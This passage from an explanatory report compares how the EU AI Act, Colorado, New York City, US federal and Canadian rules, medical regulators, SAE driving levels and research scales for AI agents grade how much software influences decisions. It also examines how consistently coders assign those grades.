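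| Visa files | Sorts papers into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels papers as more or less useful for the assessment |
| Care and health benefits | Tells a case handler a fact, such as the applicant's age | Answers the handler's legal questions about that applicant's case |
| Healthcare applications | Summarises medical reports that the handler must also review | Assesses whether an application needs an in-depth examination |

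In most of these pairs, the exempt tool handles information without judging the case. The European Commission treats software as preparatory if it gives officials general background, such as references to the relevant legislation. If the provider intends the software to produce a recommendation or evaluation for a particular case, the Commission considers its role decisive.

That is a strong assumption, since an official might reject half of the recommendations. But a provider has to classify the system before anyone uses it, when there are no records of overrides. The provider does know what kind of output the system will produce, so a rule based on output is at least workable. Osborne Clarke warn that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

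The exemption for summaries is harder to defend. A summary that leaves out a patient's relapse can change the result as much as a bad recommendation. The Commission relies on the case handler to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If handlers in a busy office read only the summaries, the software determines what evidence they consider. The system could keep its exemption even then, because the exemption depends on the use the provider intended.

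Software can also materially influence a decision without suggesting an outcome. In another of the European Commission's examples, a system flags benefit applications that may be fraudulent for a case handler to investigate. The system is high-risk because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. A system that sorts eligible applicants by priority is also high-risk if the authority has limited money or staff, because people far down the list may get help late or not at all.

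The two exemptions for completed work apply only to software used after a person has made a decision. Software that finds contradictions in that decision can count as improving it, but software that proposes a substantially different solution does not. Software that looks for unusual decisions is allowed somewhat more influence. It can prompt a person to reconsider a case, provided that the person weighs the original evidence again along with the software's finding. It is not allowed to derive criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.

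Suppose a bank's officers decide on loans without a score, and software then flags refusals that look inconsistent with earlier ones. The vendor might be able to claim the exemption if an officer reopens each flagged file. The vendor could not claim it if the software estimated how likely each applicant was to repay, because that would be profiling.

### Human review and systems built from parts

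Human review matters less under the AI Act than under Article 22, because adding a reviewer does not make a high-risk system low-risk. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reviewer's role can still be evidence of what the software does. For example, if officials do the whole assessment themselves, that helps to show that the software only prepares the file.

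The European Commission gives little weight to formal authority, as one example shows. A system searches official records and online sources about job applicants and labels each applicant low, medium or high risk. A person reviews the applications, but a company with many applicants may push those marked high-risk down the list or exclude them before anyone opens their files. The Commission concludes that the system materially influences the outcome. To conclude this, it has to predict how employers will behave, even though the formal test is the provider's intention.

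A provider also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. If the combined output of several parts materially influences a decision about someone, the European Commission treats them as one system. Suppose one program reads the income figures on a payslip, a second adds up the applicant's debts and a third turns both into a score. Reading a payslip is a narrow procedural task on its own, but here it feeds the score, so the exemption no longer applies. A separate program that books appointments with the loan officer could keep its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

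### Credit scores and related tools

For loans, the European Commission classifies as high-risk both systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that only produce a score. A credit agency's system is high-risk even if another company uses the scores to decide. This resembles the result of the SCHUFA judgment, except that nobody has to show how strongly lenders rely on the scores.

Several tools that can stop a loan are outside the category. One is software whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. Another is software that only values the collateral, although a low valuation can end a mortgage application. The draft also excludes scoring for some kinds of credit, such as travel loans, on the grounds that they are not essential services. A tool's influence therefore matters only if the tool serves a listed purpose.

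### Colorado's "materially influence"

Colorado's new law uses similar words but applies them to what happens in a decision. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending legal challenge by the company x.AI could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

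The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets two conditions for when software materially influences a decision. The software's output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", meaning more than negligible. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Consequential decisions include those about lending, jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits.

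The law it replaces, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls the new law a substantially revised approach. On this point, the main change is that the output must affect the outcome, rather than just be capable of altering it.

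How much difference this makes depends on how one reads the list after "including". Suppose hiding the scores from a bank's officers would have changed 4 of their last 200 decisions. Under the old test, all 200 scores probably counted, because any of them could have altered a result. On a strict reading of the new test, only the scores in those four decisions count. On a looser reading, scoring an applicant is itself a way of affecting the outcome, so all 200 count as long as the officers used them.

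The looser reading fits the rest of the law better. A lender must tell applicants about the software before using it to influence a decision, when the lender can't yet know which four decisions will change. The state's Attorney General may issue rules on the definition under the Colorado General Assembly's text, including presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". A presumption that a score counts whenever the officer sees it before deciding would remove most of the uncertainty.

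Colorado's law, unlike California's, still applies to a decision when a human reviews it. An applicant who is refused may request human review, which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". This would rule out an officer who confirms recommendations without reading the files.

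After refusing a loan, the lender has thirty days to describe in plain language what part the software played. This may be awkward for a bank that has never compared decisions made with and without the score, because it can report that an officer considered the score but not whether the applicant would have got the loan without it.

Some of the exclusions depend on the technology a tool uses rather than how much it influences the decision. The law does not cover spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. An officer could enter an applicant's income and debts into a spreadsheet, get a score and follow it every time. The law would cover a machine learning model that produced the same score, even though the model would have no more influence on the decision.

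### Weight, principal basis and assistance

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software for hiring and promotion if its score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Rules that the city began to enforce in July 2023 limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

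The second situation depends on whether the software's score has more weight than any other single criterion. If an employer uses five criteria, including the score, and gives each 20%, the tool is outside the definition. Raising the score to 24% and lowering the other four to 19% each brings the tool within the definition, although its influence has hardly changed.

Weights can also be a poor guide to which factor settles the outcome. Suppose an interview counts for 60% and a software score for 40%. One candidate gets 70 in the interview and 90 from the software, for a total of 78. Another gets 72 and 40, for a total of 59.2. The interviewer slightly preferred the second candidate, but the software score put the first far ahead. If interview marks are usually close together and software scores are spread out, the software scores will settle most comparisons despite their lower weight. The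 city might regard this as overruling the interviewer, but an employer that looked only at the weights would conclude that its tool was exempt. Employers first decide for themselves whether a tool is exempt, so compliance is hard to observe from outside.

US federal agencies follow a test in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. An agency's use of AI is "high-impact" when the output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Such a use is high-impact even if a human oversees it. "Principal" suggests a higher threshold than Colorado's, because a factor can be more than negligible without being a main reason for the decision. The memorandum gives no percentage, so an agency that considers a score alongside three other documents has to judge for itself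 whether the score is a principal basis.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, has a much lower threshold. It applies to federal departments and defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Assistance is enough, and it doesn't have to be substantial. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by arguing that an official makes the final decision.

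The directive is less demanding than this breadth suggests, because a department's duties depend on the system's impact level, which runs from I to IV. The department determines the level by filling in a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The impact level grades consequences and determines how much automation is allowed, but it doesn't measure how much automation there is. Identical software could get different levels when used for small grants and for residence permits, even if the official is equally active in both.

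### Informing, driving and making a diagnosis

Medical regulators grade software by both its influence on a decision and the consequences. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework for software that is a medical device in its own right. It distinguishes three uses of the software's output. Software that informs clinical management offers options or background without triggering immediate action. Software that drives clinical management helps with a diagnosis or guides the next step, for example by identifying which patients a doctor should see first. At the highest level, the output itself is used to treat or diagnose.

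The framework combines this scale with the seriousness of the patient's condition to give a category from I to IV. For a critical condition, informing software is in category II, driving software in III, and treating or diagnosing software in IV. Each is one category lower if the condition is serious but not critical. For a non-serious condition, informing and driving software are both in category I, and treating or diagnosing software is in II. Category II can therefore mean background information about a critical illness or a diagnosis of a minor one. The category is useful for deciding how closely to regulate the software, but you can't tell from it how much the doctor contributed.

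Driving is the most interesting of the three for tools that formally only advise. Software that spots a possible stroke on a scan and moves that patient to the top of the list leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. But it still affects how quickly patients are treated, including those it moves down the list. The European Commission found the same kind of influence in software that prioritizes benefit applicants.

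The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks the narrower question of whether decision support software for health professionals is a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, it is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart monitor trace. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support or offer recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

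The first criterion has little to do with influence. A program that reads scans is outside the exemption even if doctors give its output little weight. The fourth criterion is much closer to the question of who decides, because a doctor who can check the reasoning can more easily reject the advice. But it concerns whether the software makes that check possible, and a doctor may not read the explanation on the screen or, in an emergency, have time to.

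Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on these criteria, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of several options generally failed the third criterion. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The change is sensible, since adding an inappropriate option would not give the doctor a more meaningful choice. It also shows a weakness in the ten-level list, which gives software a higher level for suggesting one option than for offering several, even when only one is appropriate.

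The American and European approaches differ most over recommendations for a particular person. The FDA can leave such software unregulated if the doctor can check the reasons for the recommendation. Under the European Commission's draft, a recommendation about an individual case has a decisive role no matter how well the software explains it.

### The loan arrangements under each rule

Of these rules, only the EU's and Colorado's would apply to an ordinary private lender. The other entries in the table are for a hypothetical employer, government department or hospital that organises its decisions in the same three ways. The table is based on an ordinary consumer loan, an officer who takes account of the score, and a vendor that keeps its formula secret.

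| Rule | Key wording | Intended or actual use | Who classifies first | The three loan arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Does not "materially influence" the outcome; one of four tasks; no profiling | Intended | The provider | All high-risk, because the score profiles applicants |
| Colorado, from 2027 | More than negligible factor that "affects the outcome" | Actual; the developer's duties also depend on intended use | The lender and the developer | Confirmation and cut-off covered; advisory covered too, unless "affects" requires a changed result |
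| New York City | "Substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Actual | The employer | Advisory depends on the score's weight; confirmation covered if the recommendation outweighs everything else; cut-off covered |
| Canada | "Assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" | Planned and actual | The department | All covered; the impact level determines whether automatic refusals are allowed |
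| US federal agencies | "Principal basis" for a decision or action | Planned and actual | The agency | Advisory may be outside; confirmation probably covered; cut-off covered |
| International medical regulators | Inform, drive, or treat or diagnose | Intended | The manufacturer, subject to the national regulator | Advisory informs or drives; confirmation drives; cut-off resembles treating or diagnosing |
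| FDA decision support | Professional can independently review the basis | Intended | The developer, subject to the FDA | None exempt, because the officer can't check the formula; in the cut-off arrangement no officer sees the refusal beforehand |

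## How were the levels adapted to vehicles and AI agents?

Car makers grade their driving features in a similar way to the EU AI Act, which classifies a tool by the use its provider intends. The grades come from *J3016* (2021), a standard that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. Several researchers have since modeled grades for AI agents on it.

### Six driving levels

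J3016 covers the moment-to-moment work of driving and leaves out choices such as where to go and when. Its levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the system can't continue, and under what conditions the system works.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
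| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | User | Limited |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Any that a driver could manage |

A Level 1 feature either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 feature does both at once, but the driver still has to watch the road and correct it. At Level 3 the system monitors the road too, and the person only has to be ready to take over. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams reaches a crash where emergency crews are diverting cars, and it prompts the person in the driver's seat to drive. A Level 4 system doesn't rely on anyone taking over. If it fails or is about to leave the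 conditions its makers designed it for, it has to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by stopping, so anyone in the car is a passenger.

The ten-level list did not cover what happens when software reaches its limits, which also matters in lending. Suppose a scoring program receives an application from someone with no credit history. At one bank, it passes the file to an officer, who has to be available, like the user of a Level 3 car. At another, it refuses the applicant by default. Both banks could be at level 7 of the list for their ordinary refusals, even though they treat this applicant very differently.

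A Level 5 car can go to more places than a Level 4 vehicle, but both levels divide the work between person and vehicle in the same way. A passenger on a Level 4 campus shuttle does no more driving than a passenger in a Level 5 car.

The levels also leave out some software that can determine whether a car crashes. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise a car above Level 0, because it acts only for a moment and the driver's job stays the same. J3016 grades how the driver and the system divide the driving on a sustained basis, so a feature can strongly affect one outcome without changing the grade.

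### What a manufacturer's grade can and can't tell a coder

A level applies to a driving feature while it is running, not to the car as a whole. The same car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, so the level in use can change several times during one trip.

The manufacturer determines the level when it designs the feature and tells users how to use it properly. The published scope of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that a person's "role" is what they are expected to do, given the system's design. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, even though they are neglecting it.

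This makes grading easy for anyone with the manufacturer's documents. Two coders who read that a feature is Level 2 will both record Level 2, and the grade won't change even if the driver falls asleep.

It is much harder to work out the level by watching the car. Two cars on a motorway could both steer, brake and respond to traffic for an hour without help, even though one is Level 2 and the other Level 4. Those levels differ in who is supposed to act if something goes wrong, which an hour without problems doesn't reveal. SAE International acknowledges that the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* gives coders a minimum set of functions for each level and a method for classifying features. A checklist like this can show that a feature lacks something its claimed level requires. It is less useful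 for confirming a level, because a manufacturer may give a car every function of a Level 4 system and still expect the driver to supervise.

### Grading agents by the user's role

Some scales for AI agents follow J3016 closely. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses six levels for agents that manage and analyse data. At L2 the agent carries out procedures inside a workflow that people have arranged. At L3 it arranges the workflow under supervision, and at L4 it finds and solves problems unsupervised. An L5 agent also invents new methods. As with cars, L4 already works without a person, so the step to L5 measures something other than human involvement.

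Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang avoid this by defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines each of its five levels by the user's role.

An operator (L1) plans the work and asks the agent for help with tasks such as summarising a report. A collaborator (L2) shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit anything it produces and can take over at any time. A consultant (L3) gives preferences and feedback to an agent that leads the work, but may be unable to take direct control. An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when the agent needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential action. An observer (L5) can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

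L3 and L4 agents differ partly in how they ask questions. When writing up research, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already proposed six autonomy levels as part of their "Levels of AGI" scheme (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people at most tasks). *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, notes that Morris and colleagues grade the agent's role, while Feng and colleagues grade the user's. The two scales match only approximately.

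| Feng and colleagues: the user is | Nearest level in Morris and colleagues: the AI is |
|---|---|
| L1, an operator | 1, a tool, or 2, a consultant |
| L2, a collaborator | 3, a collaborator |
| L3, a consultant | 4, an expert |
| L4, an approver | Between 4 and 5 |
| L5, an observer | 5, an agent |

The term "consultant" can mislead anyone comparing the two. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user when the AI is in charge.

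### Capability and permission

Both groups distinguish what an agent can do from what people let it do, but Feng and colleagues separate the two further. Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining which one people choose. For example, someone learning to drive may want a car with no automation even when self-driving cars are everywhere. They expect full autonomy to work only with AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, they still list autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

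That is a prediction about which uses will succeed, and people can still deploy weaker software. In the bank's cut-off arrangement, a simple formula is enough to refuse people without an officer's involvement. Feng and colleagues allow for such cases. They say that a less capable agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks, while a very capable one may have to consult its user before every action.

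The separation is harder to maintain in their proposed test for assigning levels, the assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, say 80%, it is L5. If it doesn't, the user gives approvals, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needed to reach the chosen rate.

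But an agent may fail when working alone because its developers make it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough at the task, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A better model could also raise an agent's level even if the developers hadn't changed when the agent must consult the user. The test measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much control its design gives the user.

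### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried to grade agents without running them, which is cheaper than testing and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during a test. They examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which several AI agents can exchange messages and use tools.

Three researchers looked for particular settings in each application's code and graded it low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how easily someone can monitor it. For human involvement, the setting "always", which makes an agent seek input after every step, gets a low grade. "Terminate", which involves the person only in ending the work, gets a middle grade, and "never" gets a high one.

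After discussion, the researchers gave seven of the ten applications the high grade for human involvement and eight the high grade for actions, usually because the agents could run any code they wrote. An application's grades could differ between attributes. GPT-Academic always consulted its user but had high grades for actions, environment and interaction. Composio never consulted its user, but its agents interacted in a fixed order.

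The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for interaction between agents, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for monitoring and 0.30 for actions. The figure for actions may exaggerate the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category. But the possible actions were also hard to trace, because developers could add their own tools.

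The grade can be wrong even when there is agreement on human involvement. Two applications, Dream Team and a version of GraphRAG, each had one agent that involved a person and others that worked without one. Under the coding rules, mixed settings should get the middle grade, but the researchers gave Dream Team the high grade and GraphRAG the low one, perhaps because the person was a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG. That may be sensible, but the settings alone don't explain it.

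Code also can't show how people use an application, which is Feng and colleagues' main objection to the method. Inspecting code is better suited to finding what developers permit. For example, Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence over how much supervision agents get.

### Watching people use an agent

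Anthropic's 2026 study of its programming agent, Claude Code, measured use directly, including how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Anthropic concedes that running time is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. The increase in running time was also smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions were changing as well as the agent's abilities. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

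The study also found that users with more experience approved everything automatically more often and interrupted more often. A session with automatic approval is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. The agent doesn't ask for permission, which suggests L5, but the user can stop and redirect it, which is closer to L3.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrected the agent, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also examined 500,000 completed runs to see why the agent stopped by itself. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. The user is a consultant in the first case and an approver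 in the other two, so the user's role can change from one stop to the next.

For other companies' agents that run on its models, Anthropic could see only individual actions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the 998,481 actions sampled. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved, so the true shares are probably lower.

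The automatic approval figures describe an older version of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most individual and team plans would stop asking users to approve each action. Instead, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. A low rate of human approval used to mean that the user had chosen to give up a safeguard, but now it may only mean that the user never changed the default settings.

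### One refund request, several grades

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and a customer reports that a £180 coffee machine arrived cracked. The agent can check the order, the courier's delivery photo, the warehouse's packing record and the customer's earlier claims. It then refuses the claim or prepares a refund. A clerk can read the agent's log and stop it.

The shop's normal setting requires the clerk's approval for payments but not for the agent's choice of evidence. The clerk can choose a stricter setting to edit the list of evidence and approve every outcome, or a looser one that lets the agent pay up to £200 without asking. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the grades are roughly as follows.

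| Step | Stricter setting | Normal setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which records to open | L2 | L5 | L5 |
| Refusing a claim | L4 | L5 | L5 |
| Refunding £180 | L4 | L4 | L5 |
| Refunding £260 | L4 | L4 | L4 |

The clerk might start a session on the stricter setting, switch to normal once the agent seems reliable, and move to the looser one at noon because small refunds keep interrupting their other work. A £180 refund would then be L4 at eleven o'clock and L5 at one, even though the model, tools and code were the same.

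The second row is easy to overlook. An agent that needs approval only to pay a claim can refuse one without asking anyone. This protects the shop's money, but a customer with a good claim can be turned down without any person seeing the case, much like a loan applicant below the cut-off.

### Hundreds of choices before one approval

The clerk decides only whether to pay the £180, but by the time the agent asks, it may have made 300 small choices about what to search for, which records to open and what to put in its summary. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They leave the question open but suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of action that needs approval.

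The number of choices an agent makes is a poor measure of how much it contributes to the decision. Most of the 300 may be choices any clerk would have made the same way. But if the agent never opens the courier's photo, and the photo shows the machine undamaged on the customer's doorstep, that omission could decide the case. The clerk sees nothing suspicious in the summary and approves the payment. The payment step is rated L4 whether or not the agent opened the photo.

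Asking the clerk to approve every search wouldn't necessarily help, because the clerk may stop reading the requests. Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and list it as an unsolved problem for approvers. Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that they cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its argument is plausible for the refund agent. The clerk would learn more from a list of the records the agent didn't open than from 300 requests to open a record.

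A single level for the whole agent leaves some of this out. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Under the normal setting, the refund agent would need an L5 certificate because it chooses evidence and refuses claims alone. It would need the same certificate if it also paid out unlimited sums without asking, so the certificate would not show the difference that matters most to the shop. A certificate covering only payments would rate the agent L4 but leave out its unsupervised refusals.

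*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses the same five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. A company that graded the refund agent by its payments could therefore supervise it less than one that graded it by its refusals. A level is informative if it is reported with the step and the setting it applies to, as in "L4 for payments and L5 for refusals, under the normal setting".

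## Do coders reading the same documents assign the same level?

A grade such as "L4 for payments and L5 for refusals" is more useful if a second person reading the same manual would assign it too. Researchers call this agreement inter-rater reliability and measure it before the coders discuss their grades. The simplest measure is the share of systems on which the coders agree, but it can make a weak scheme look reliable.

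### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read the documents for 100 systems and record whether each system supports a person's decision or decides by itself.

| | Coder B: supports | Coder B: decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: supports | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Coder A: decides | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 85 systems. But both choose "supports" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. Both would choose "supports" in 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, of cases and "decides" in 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 78%.

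Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Here that is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. By a common convention, 0.31 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect".

Coder A found 12 systems that decide and coder B found 13, so a report that published only these counts would look much the same whichever coder wrote it. But the coders agreed on only 5 of the 20 systems that at least one of them put in that category. A regulator who wanted a list of the systems that decide would get very different lists from the two coders.

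Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the coders had agreed on 45 systems that support and 40 that decide, and disagreed on the other 15 as before, they would still have agreed on 85%. But chance agreement would have fallen to about 50%, and kappa would have risen to 0.70. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of grades.

### When the levels are in order

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 the same as one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. On a five-level scale, linear weights count a one-level gap as a quarter of the largest possible disagreement, and quadratic weights count it as a sixteenth.

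Weighting kappa by the size of each disagreement can raise it noticeably. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026) graded first-year students' prompts to AI by how much the student contributed. A second coder independently graded 261 of the prompts. Kappa was 0.82 without weights and 0.88 with linear weights, which suggests that many of the disagreements were between neighbouring tiers.

Another option is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits projects with more than two coders, or in which some coders graded only some of the systems. Its version for ordered levels bases the distance between two levels on how many of the coders' grades fall between them. Linear and quadratic weights instead assume that the steps between levels are equally large, which is doubtful when the levels are only ranks.

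Weighting can also understate the disagreement that matters most. Suppose a person must approve every action at level 3 but can only veto actions at level 4. If one coder chooses level 3 and another chooses level 4, they are only one step apart, but they disagree about whether anyone has to look at the case. If a rule or policy depends on that boundary, a study should also report how often coders put a system on the same side of it.

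### Medical devices and surgical robots

Medical devices are convenient to grade because regulators publish a document for each approval. Two investigators separately graded 49 machine learning devices that the FDA had approved by February 2020, assessing each device's level of autonomy and the latest stage of the decision that it automated.

Their scale had three levels. At the first level, the device is assistive, and the clinician has to confirm or approve what it provides. At the second, the device supplies information on its own, and the clinician uses it to decide. At the third, the device supplies a decision that someone can act on, for example that a scan needs urgent attention. The investigators put 23 devices at the first level, 12 at the second and 14 at the third. By stage, 4 devices helped with acquiring information, 14 with analysis, 29 with selecting a decision and 2 with carrying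 it out.

The investigators measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, reaches 1 when the coders agree perfectly. It was 0.97 for the level but only 0.70 for the stage. One likely reason is that many approvals contained a sentence that helped both coders grade the level, by making the clinician responsible for the final decision or warning against relying on the device alone. To grade the stage, the coders had to judge whether a measurement or a mark on an image already amounted to a decision, which is the unclear border between analysis and selection described earlier.

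A more reliable grade is not necessarily more valid. Coders graded software that reported whether a heart trace showed signs of a heart attack as assistive, the lowest level. They graded software that only reduced noise in scans one level higher, because the clinician didn't have to approve its output. The coders applied the rules correctly, but few doctors would agree that the noise filter contributes more to a diagnosis.

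*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) applied the same three levels to 104 devices approved between May 2021 and April 2023. It classed 52% as assistive, 27% as autonomous information and 21% as autonomous decision. In the earlier sample, the shares were 47%, 24% and 29%. The abstract gives no figure for agreement between coders, so the apparent fall in the share of autonomous decision devices might reflect a change in the products or in how people coded them.

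In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 robots from 37,981 database records. They put 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, 4 at Level 2, where the robot can perform a preprogrammed task, and 3 at Level 3, where the robot proposes a plan for the particular patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves. None reached Level 4 or 5.

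One researcher screened the records and picked out the robots. Lee and colleagues published no agreement figure for the levels. With so many robots at Level 1, two coders who used the levels in these proportions would agree on about 75% of the robots by chance, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.61.

Most of the Level 1 grades are probably uncontroversial, but Levels 2 and 3 look harder to tell apart. Two orthopaedic robots from one manufacturer have different grades. The TSolution One is at Level 3 because its software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy. The TMINI is at Level 2. It is a handheld tool that follows a surgical plan based on a CT scan and compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. The grade depends largely on who or what drew up the plan, and a coder might not find that in a short product summary.

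Coders can also assign different levels if they read different documents. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning features that the FDA summaries didn't mention. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to emphasise that none of the systems it has cleared has any autonomy, so a coder who followed the agency would give all 49 robots the same level.

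### Grading published systems on the ten levels

Two reviews applied the restated ten-level list to systems described in research papers. In *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, two coders read each of 36 papers. They found five of the levels in use. The most common was level 3, where the computer offers a few options, which they found in 20 papers.

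The reviewers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that either chose. If one coder marks a tool as level 3 and the other marks it as both 3 and 4, their agreement is one half. This could happen with Dupo, a tool that suggests several chart designs in one part of the program and a single next step in another. Average agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 across the review's attributes. The main text gives no separate figure for the level of automation, and the measure doesn't correct for agreement by chance. The reviewers thought that the way a paper presented its information affected whether coders could find it.

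*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of AI systems that explain their output. It placed systems that automate a whole analysis at levels 4 and 5, and most of the conversational systems at level 3. Its description of the method does not give the number of coders or an agreement figure.

One of their examples shows how far apart two careful coders could be. They assign level 10 to software that carries out, by itself, an action the user has chosen. On the restated list, level 10 means that the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Another coder might decline to assign a level, or choose level 1 because the person made the decision. With level 1, the coders would be nine levels apart while agreeing on the facts, because the list has no level for software that only carries out a person's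 choice.

The other levels may still be useful. Neither review was likely to include software that acts without telling anyone, because the first included only tools in which a person and the software share the initiative, and the second looked at studies of people using AI advice.

### Explicit rules and borderline grades

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, avoided some of these problems by writing a rule for each grade. They asked developers at Microsoft what role they wanted AI to play in their work and what they did not want it to handle. The 448 developers who wrote replies gave 1,535 answers about particular tasks, and the researchers graded each answer by the most autonomy the developer would accept.

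At L1 the developer wants no AI involvement. At L2 the AI only makes suggestions, and at L3 it may do the work but the developer has to approve the result. At L4 the AI goes ahead unless the developer vetoes it, and at L5 it acts with minimal human involvement.

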